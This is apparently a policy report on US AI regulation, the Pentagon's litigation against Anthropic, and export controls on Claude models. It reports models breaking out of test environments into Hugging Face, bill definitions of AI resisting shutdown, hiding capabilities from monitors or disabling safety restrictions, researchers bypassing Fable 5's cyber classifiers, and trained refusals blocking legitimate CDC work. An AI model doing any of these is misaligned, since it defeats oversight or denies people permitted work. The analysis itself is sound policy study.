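The largest developers would have to hire verification organizations to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is sensible in principle but hard to apply, because an optimistic estimate of a model's contribution to medicine could justify accepting considerable danger. An organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but only the secretary could act on the warning.

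States would keep a role in enforcement. A state attorney general could sign up to receive reports and sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million a day. If the US attorney general then sued over the same violations, the court would have to pause the state's case. A state could therefore act if the federal government did not, but an administration that wanted to protect a developer might file its own case and pursue it slowly.

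### An order after something has gone wrong

Homeland Security could use the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) only after an incident. The act would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. These companies would have to be able to stop a model running, cut off users and shut the model down completely. A developer can do all this to a model on its own servers, but not to copies of an open model on other people's computers.

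Four kinds of incident would allow the secretary to give an order:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a system behaves in a way its developer did not intend and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- a system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

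The death and damage thresholds are far below the FRONTIER Act's 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage. The other three kinds of incident need not hurt anyone. An AI agent that switched off a safety restriction to finish a programming job faster could qualify. The secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so a minor incident should not justify a complete shutdown.

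All four definitions exclude red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and "other structured testing". OpenAI was testing its models when they broke into Hugging Face, so it could argue that even this incident would not count. Homeland Security could reply that the exclusion is meant for controlled environments and that the models had left theirs. The text may leave this question open because it dates from 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

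The Kill Switch Act would give a developer faster access to a court than the FRONTIER Act, but less protection in other respects. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would be considered denied if the secretary did not answer within five days. The developer could also petition the D.C. Circuit without waiting for a final order, but the shutdown would stay in force in the meantime unless the court paused it. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and does not require the secretary to explain how to get it lifted.

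Supporters say the bill could help the industry. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network argues that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", because customers will trust systems that their developers can stop. This is a good argument for requiring companies to have shutdown controls, but it is less relevant to whether a cabinet secretary should be able to order their use.

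### Access before release

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has focused on getting the government early access to models. His July bill, S. 5061, would require developers to register their frontier models and give the NSA the weights and technical details at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The June executive order also offers the NSA early access, but only if the developer agrees.

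A company that refused would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. That minimum comes to $36.5 million a year, less than 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion. Only a much larger fine would likely stop such a company from releasing an important product.

Warner's bill would also create an AI risk board inside NIST. The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). The FRONTIER Act uses a computing threshold, which is easier to apply but could miss a small model with a dangerous skill. Under Warner's definition, a company might need to test its model to find out whether the law applied.

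### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's plan

Anthropic's October draft would let officials block a model only if they first persuaded a judge that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would strongly protect developers from a secretary who wanted to punish them. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, so the delay could be short, but the government would need to have its evidence ready.

Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not require outside evaluators to have a license, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to license verification organizations and lets it revoke the license of any that loses its independence. Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

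Amodei's own plan, published in November as *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

Blocking training is a much larger power than blocking a release. It could prevent accidents inside a company, such as the break-ins during tests last summer. But officials would have to predict what a model might do before it existed, and courts would find those predictions hard to check.

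### Has industry written its own rules?

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who had secured the shorter review period in the June order, had dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture". The term describes companies shaping regulation to suit themselves, often by imposing costs that smaller rivals cannot afford.

Anthropic's lobbying gives some reason for suspicion, because the rules would govern its own products and a large company can pay for evaluators and lawyers more easily than a small one. But the heaviest duties in the two House bills apply only to companies with very large budgets or revenues. Amodei's waiting period would probably slow the leading developers first, which would give their competitors time to catch up.

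The charge of capture is more convincing when applied to the details of Anthropic's October draft, because a company that helps write the law can ask for evaluators without licenses and a high threshold for government action. On those points the charge resembles the safety groups' complaint, although Sacks wants less regulation and the groups want more.

### Is the power to block too weak?

On 16 September, ARI (2026) and other organizations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders to demand binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and continued freedom for states to go beyond the federal rules. The groups argued that technology companies had repeatedly shown they could not be trusted to set their own rules.

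An emergency power alone would not meet these demands, because it applies only to the most dangerous models or after something has gone wrong. Under Anthropic's draft, officials might be unable to prove a danger they had good reason to suspect, because the developer usually holds most of the evidence about what its model can do.

Defenders of a high bar for blocking a model can reply that blocking should be rare, and that audits and incident reports should deal with ordinary problems. This is persuasive if the statute also gives officials the information they need. The FRONTIER Act's audits, reports and minimum requirements partly provide that information and partly meet the groups' first two demands, but its preemption clause conflicts with the third.

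Preemption can also outweigh a federal bill's strengths. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act displaces far fewer and is less open to this criticism.

### Would it give a hostile administration a stronger tool?

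The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out a drawback of the Lieu–Moran bill: the Trump administration would decide when to use the kill switch. Members of Congress who think officials have already misused procurement and export laws may reasonably hesitate to give them a power written specifically for AI.

Supporters correctly reply that officials are already restricting models without published criteria or deadlines. But under the reasoning in *Youngstown*, a statute would make those restrictions harder to challenge. A company could no longer argue that officials lacked the power, only that they had misused it, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

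The FRONTIER Act answers this objection much better than the Kill Switch Act. It creates a new power but closes off some of the old ones, and it makes officials renew their findings. The Kill Switch Act adds a power and leaves all the others in place. A hostile secretary could use a minor incident to order a long shutdown, and the developer would have to hope that the D.C. Circuit acted quickly. The Kill Switch Act would be safer against abuse if it had an expiry date and a clause like the FRONTIER Act's that limits the use of other powers.

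### Why the Senate talks stalled

Senate negotiators tried to combine a general safety duty with a power to block models. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, worked on the bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Developers would owe a "duty of care", which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays this account from a Reuters report based partly on two Senate aides.

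Such a duty is broader than a promise to follow a published safety framework. A company could follow its framework exactly and still break the law if its design was careless. The drawback is that developers might not know what counts as careful until a regulator or court tells them.

The senators had not settled how much power the government should have, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz wrote that he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological and nuclear threats. He had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

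The disagreements were public by 11 September. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had posted her concerns on X. Five days later, the safety groups sent their letter opposing any trade of strong state laws for weaker federal ones. On the same day, Lori Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act at once, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

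By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and January, which Cruz said frustrated him.

No single disagreement clearly stopped the bill. The override of state laws probably made a compromise harder, because many Republicans wanted it in return for new federal duties and the safety groups opposed it. Trump also signed his voluntary accord with developers on the day the standstill became public. Senators who disliked regulation could then say that companies were already acting, although the talks had stalled before the signing.

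### What changes in January 2027

Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, so they will choose which bills get hearings and votes, including any bills from 2026 that sponsors reintroduce.

House members from both parties had begun preparing before the new Congress met. On 19 November Trahan published the summary that calls for a federal floor. The same day, Beyer, Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released the outline of a separate proposal, the SAFE AI Act, which *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents as a bipartisan safety bill.

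Smith thinks the elections could bring both tougher oversight and a federal standard. Oversight is easier, because committees can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's signature. The Center for American Progress wants hearings on the export controls against Anthropic and the restricted release of GPT-5.6, and it urged the next Congress to make them a priority if the current one did not hold them. The hearings could reveal what officials asked developers to change and what evidence they had.

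Passing a law will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill that limits his powers. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A bill will therefore need Republican votes and probably Trump's consent.

The change of control also upsets the bargain behind the 2026 House bills, in which developers and Republicans would get relief from state laws in return for federal duties. Democrats now have less reason to offer that relief, but if the new bill sets only minimum standards that states can exceed, the White House has less reason to accept limits on the executive.

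Supporters could instead try to attach a few limits to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The limits would fit there, since Congress used earlier defense bills to enact the Export Control Reform Act and to create the supply-chain power now in section 3252. Presidents also find the bill hard to reject. When Trump vetoed it in December 2020, Congress overrode him within days.

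## Can the Pentagon exclude a developer over its terms of use?

Congress wrote two procurement laws to keep spies and saboteurs out of government computers. In March 2026 the Pentagon used both laws to issue designations against Anthropic, which had openly refused to let the military use Claude for two purposes. Courts have since split over the two designations, but for now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work.

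### The demand for "any lawful use"

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, apparently without much trouble. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts this history.

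Military customers had looser terms than commercial ones. They could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and to conduct offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could identify a target and attack it without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the military was using Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions, which existed only in the contract.

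In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. Amodei thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. For example, an agency might hold millions of lawfully collected records, more than its staff could ever read, and a model could search all of them for one person's movements. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it could not accept these limits.

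Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

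Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth also wrote in his post about the designation that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

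The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designations the next day. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. Michael emailed Amodei that morning about the latest draft of a contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

### The two procurement statutes

Hegseth relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress passed in 2010, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two statutes define supply-chain risk similarly, but the differences mattered in court.

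| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| To what end | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise degrade the system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate the product or the information on it |
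| What it protects | National security systems, such as those used for intelligence or weapons | Information technology more generally, including software and services |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Advice required first | A joint recommendation by senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence | A joint recommendation by the chief acquisition and information officers, including a risk assessment |
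| Notice to the supplier | None required beforehand | Notice and 30 days to respond, which an agency head may delay for an urgent security need |
| Where a supplier can sue | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

Under either law, the Pentagon can bar a company from its contracts and subcontracts, but Hegseth cannot forbid defense contractors to deal with Anthropic in business unrelated to that work. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) warns, however, that a section 4713 designation could start a process in the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body, that ends with the company's exclusion from the whole federal government.

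Anthropic knew of no earlier designation under section 4713. As far as it knew, the government had publicly used the wider 2018 law only once, against a Swiss company with Russian backing.

### Does an open restriction fit the definition?

Suppose a company sells drones to the Army with software that prevents them from flying near civilian airports, and the company explains this limit in the manual. Whether the company is a supply-chain risk under section 4713 depends on how broadly a court reads a few words in the statute.

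The company counts as "any person", even if it is American and has no foreign ties. It would be much harder to call it "an adversary", as section 3252 requires. It has not committed sabotage, because the drones work exactly as described in the manual. The Army may regard the flight limit as an "unwanted function", but the company did not add it maliciously, and the limit does not extract any data.

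The remaining phrase is "otherwise manipulate". If "manipulate" means "control", every manufacturer manipulates the design of its own products. If it takes its meaning from nearby words such as "sabotage", it suggests tampering, which does not include an openly advertised limit.

The manipulation must also be done "so as to" deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate the product's use. The flight limit denies the Army a use in the everyday sense of "deny", but the word could mean something narrower here, such as cutting off a system that its owner is relying on.

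The answer may also depend on whether the restriction is built into the product or appears only in the contract. An instruction in a drone's manual to avoid airports doesn't change how the drone works. Similarly, the two prohibitions on military use that started the dispute were contract terms and didn't change Claude. But Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, and that training does change the product. The Pentagon therefore has a better argument about Claude's trained refusals than about the contract terms.

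Before excluding a product that meets the definition, the agency head must find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would reasonably work. In the drone example, the Army could instead ask for a version without the limit or buy from someone else.

### The California rulings for Anthropic

On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. To show how broad Trump's order was, Lin wrote in her preliminary injunction ruling (2026) that it would have barred the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means.

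In her final ruling, on 27 August, Lin went further and found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, which she read as aimed at hidden acts by hostile parties. Michael had argued in his memo that Anthropic's restrictive terms gave it an "operational veto" and so made it a supply-chain risk. Lin replied that a supplier does not become an adversary by publicly insisting on a contract term.

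The government also changed its account of the danger. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic then gave evidence that it could not access a model once the military had deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. A deployed model does not change on its own, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version before the military uses it. By 24 March Michael was writing only about the risk from updates, and government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. Lin noted that many software suppliers could attempt something similar. Anthropic differed from them only in having asked questions and publicly defended its terms.

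Lin also found serious procedural errors. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who oversaw research and engineering, wrote it while he was still negotiating with the company. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. His letters to Congress left out the discussion of alternatives that the statute requires.

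On due process, Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before damaging its reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work. She relied on the D.C. Circuit's decision earlier that month in *Hesai*, which required such notice before the Pentagon labeled a company a "Chinese military company".

Lin also found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. The government said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic had kept its two restrictions for two years without anyone calling them a security threat, and the first threat of a designation came after the dispute became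 public. Michael had also written that the company's risk level rose partly because it was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to order contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. But Anthropic lost its separate claim, based on *Youngstown*, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin thought the company's brief references to procurement statutes and Congress's control of spending were not enough to prove this.

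### The D.C. Circuit's rulings for the Pentagon

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the section 4713 designation while it heard the case, mainly because of the balance of harms. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military gets AI during a war. The ruling left open whether the designation was legal.

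The judges seemed divided at the 19 May hearing. Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports.

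The judges ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Katsas, joined by Rao, found "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a risk covered by the statute. Katsas gave three reasons. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. And a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would do what it needed.

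The majority did not require bad intent. It read "manipulate" as skillfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it. On this reading, the statute depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", a line quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case.

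Two of the incidents look less serious in Lin's account. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive raised the question about the overseas operation with a software vendor. Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. Still, the CDC episode shows that a trained refusal can unintentionally block legitimate government work.

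Anthropic's constitutional claims also failed. On due process, Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon had promptly told the company that it was excluded and why, then given it a fair chance to object. The Pentagon had completed a reconsideration by early June, and the court reviewed the original decision together with a second petition from Anthropic. On the First Amendment, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

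### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson's dissent rested entirely on the meaning of "supply chain risk". Using the same rules of interpretation as the majority, along with the statute's legislative history, she concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic, by contrast, had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow. If Henderson's reading had prevailed, the court would not have needed to decide whether the Pentagon had also violated the Constitution.

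She also objected that, under the majority's "sterilized definition," any other supplier willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon found unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating its own product. The drone maker would therefore become a supply-chain risk if the Army wanted to fly its drones near airports.

The text gives the majority some support. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, and in 2018 it wrote "any person" where the 2010 law had "an adversary". But Henderson's reading makes better sense of the list as a whole. If "manipulate" covers any control over a product, it is hard to see why Congress also needed to mention sabotage or malicious functions.

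The legislative history also favors her. Anthropic's brief cites a Senate report whose main examples were Russia's Kaspersky and the Chinese telecommunications firms Huawei and ZTE. The fear in each case was that a foreign government would secretly exploit a supplier's access. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

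### How both judgments can stand

The two courts ruled on different laws, and neither can overrule the other. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review section 4713 decisions, so Lin could not review that designation. Appeals from her court go to the Ninth Circuit, so the D.C. Circuit could not reverse her judgment on section 3252 or the two posts. A supplier can also meet section 4713's definition but not section 3252's, because only section 3252 requires an adversary.

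As a result, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic under section 4713, but officials cannot enforce Trump's government-wide order or Hegseth's ban on commercial ties. Civilian agencies can still buy from the company, and some wanted its newer model, Mythos.

The rulings on speech are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day after the same negotiations, yet Lin found that he was punishing criticism, while Katsas found that he was responding to a refused contract term.

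Hegseth's ultimatum is good evidence for Katsas's view. Hegseth made the threat depend on whether Anthropic accepted the clause, and did not demand that the company stop talking to the press. But the government told Lin that it feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of" the Pentagon's contractual rights. She took this as a concession that accepting the clause would not have saved Anthropic.

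Both motives were probably present, but Michael's complaints about the press make it doubtful that the Pentagon would have designated a company that refused the same clause in private. Trump's order is even harder to explain as a response to a military contract, because it also applied to agencies that had no part in the dispute.

### What contractors may do

A defense contractor cannot use Claude for work on a Pentagon contract but can use it for other customers. For example, a company that writes targeting software for the Air Force and billing software for hospitals could use Claude only for the billing software.

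Shared work is more difficult, because if the company used Claude to write code that appears in both programs, it may have to find and replace that code in the Air Force version. Trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contain Anthropic-assisted work. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) made a similar complaint to the D.C. Circuit about the burden of compliance, and argued that the Pentagon had in effect debarred Anthropic without following the debarment process.

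In March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices and contractors 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from the military's systems and defense work. Cautious contractors may go further than the law requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic products altogether. Keeping separate software for defense and other work could cost more than switching models.

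The designations affected Anthropic's other business before the courts ruled. More than 100 corporate customers contacted the company with concerns about the designations. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude in its non-military work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could eliminate between half and all of its revenue from Pentagon-related clients and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

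These figures are Anthropic's own estimate, and the government pointed out that the company's revenue had kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company. Her judgment still blocks the broadest measures, so the estimate probably overstates what the section 4713 exclusion alone costs Anthropic.

### Declining a product or blacklisting its maker

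The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. AFPI argues that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how to fight a war, and that a supplier that can withhold or limit an important tool creates a danger even if it doesn't intend sabotage. In AFPI's view, if Claude declined to analyze a threat during an attack, soldiers could die whether the refusal came from malice or from a cautious training rule.

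The risk of an unwanted refusal in combat is a good reason not to buy Claude, since testing can catch many such refusals but perhaps not all. Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and their terms. It objects to officials using a sabotage law when ordinary procurement rules would let them end its contracts, deny it new ones or negotiate its removal from a subcontract.

Government lawyers replied that these ordinary powers might not be enough when Anthropic is a subcontractor. The concern is reasonable, since a weapons program might depend on Claude through another company's software, but Lin noted that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memo. The Pentagon could also write a rule forbidding all its contractors to use any model that might refuse a lawful military task. Such a rule would keep Claude out of sensitive systems without labeling one company a security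 threat.

The majority's reading also gives suppliers a bad incentive. As Anthropic argued in its brief, a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and done the damage secretly. A supplier that openly explains what its product will not do now risks exclusion for saying so, which may encourage others to keep quiet about their products' limits. The Pentagon would be worse off if it learned about those limits during an operation.

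The government's case therefore justifies refusing to use Claude, and probably keeping it out of defense subcontracts. It is a much weaker justification for treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. A court may defer to the Pentagon about which model is reliable enough for combat, but it need not treat an open disagreement over contract terms as sabotage.

### The appeals

A month after Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, Krumins still listed it as ongoing and recorded no settlement. If the full court adopted Henderson's reading, it would probably overturn the section 4713 exclusion. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, but it would need another legal basis to keep the model out of its contractors' work.

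The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The government was expected to appeal her August judgment as well, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. If the Ninth Circuit reversed that judgment completely, the section 3252 designation could return and Trump's order could take effect again. If it agreed with Lin on the First Amendment, it would disagree with the D.C. Circuit about why the Pentagon acted against Anthropic.

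Only the Supreme Court could resolve such a conflict for the whole country. It would have to decide whether the government may exclude a supplier that both refuses a contract term and criticizes the government for demanding it. The Court often waits for appeals courts to disagree before taking a case, but they cannot disagree about the meaning of section 4713, because only the D.C. Circuit may review decisions under it. The majority's definition will stand unless the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court overturns it.

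Congress could settle the statutory question more directly by changing "any person" to "an adversary" in section 4713, or by limiting the section to deceptive conduct. The Pentagon could then no longer use the law against a supplier merely for restricting its product openly. Officials could still insist on "any lawful use" in their contracts and reject companies that refused.

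## Can Commerce take a model off the market with an export-control letter?

Export controls normally restrict what companies send abroad, such as advanced chips or the plans for a missile part. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied them to two AI models that customers used over the internet. Anthropic withdrew both models within hours, for Americans as well as foreigners. Commerce had a good legal argument for controlling copies of the models but a weak one for controlling ordinary customers' use of them. It lifted the controls after 18 days, before any court had ruled.

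### Release and shutdown, 9 to 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted organizations for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack.

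Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government then learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying it now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. "Foreign person" broadly covers anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, which could include a French engineer working in Chicago and some of Anthropic's own staff. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, a customer later alleged in a lawsuit that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties.

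Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. An internet address may suggest where someone is, but not their nationality. Blocking connections from abroad would have left the company in breach of the order, because foreign nationals in the United States could still have used the models, so it shut off both models for everyone. Friendly governments lost access too. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing the models when they went offline, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

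### What each side said about the danger

The administration published no explanation with the letter, but David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave its side. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes his account. According to Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could get past Fable's safeguards and make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks presented the export controls as a last resort against a developer that "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

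Anthropic denied that the danger was serious. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it objected that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to every such bypass, and that recalling models on this basis would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

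Anthropic later tested older and weaker models on the same vulnerabilities and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify them. Every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models. If these results are right, the recall kept very little from attackers, who could have used another model.

But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only what the Amazon researchers had found. Officials could reasonably have worried that someone would extend the technique to more dangerous tasks. In about two weeks, Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. This suggests that asking it to fix the problem was not unreasonable, though the new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests.

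Some observers suspected that retaliation was another motive, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic over the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designations. Defense Secretary Hegseth welcomed the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. But officials held daily talks with Anthropic and ended the controls in under three weeks, which makes retaliation seem less likely.

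### How the models returned

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June. Two days later, four members of the House wrote to Lutnick with questions about it, and on 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government.

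On 26 June Lutnick partly relented, writing in a second letter that there were now "appropriate safeguards" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that an annex named the partners, and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own.

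Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes that the second letter did not mention Fable 5. Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, therefore came back before the safer Fable 5. This made some sense because the partners were American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure and could use Mythos to find flaws in their own systems. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change".

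Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to make sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, as Fortune (2026) reports. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the decision as following a set of security commitments. Anthropic listed four:

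- giving designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff helping them run tests;
- telling the government quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and sharing the fixes so that officials can test them;
- setting up teams for joint security research and providing computing power for government tests;
- working with officials and competitors on a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

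Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, so these promises partly extended existing arrangements. But the company made them while officials were deciding whether it could sell its best product. After the controls ended, it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners, including foreign ones, could use Mythos 5.

### The two legal grounds

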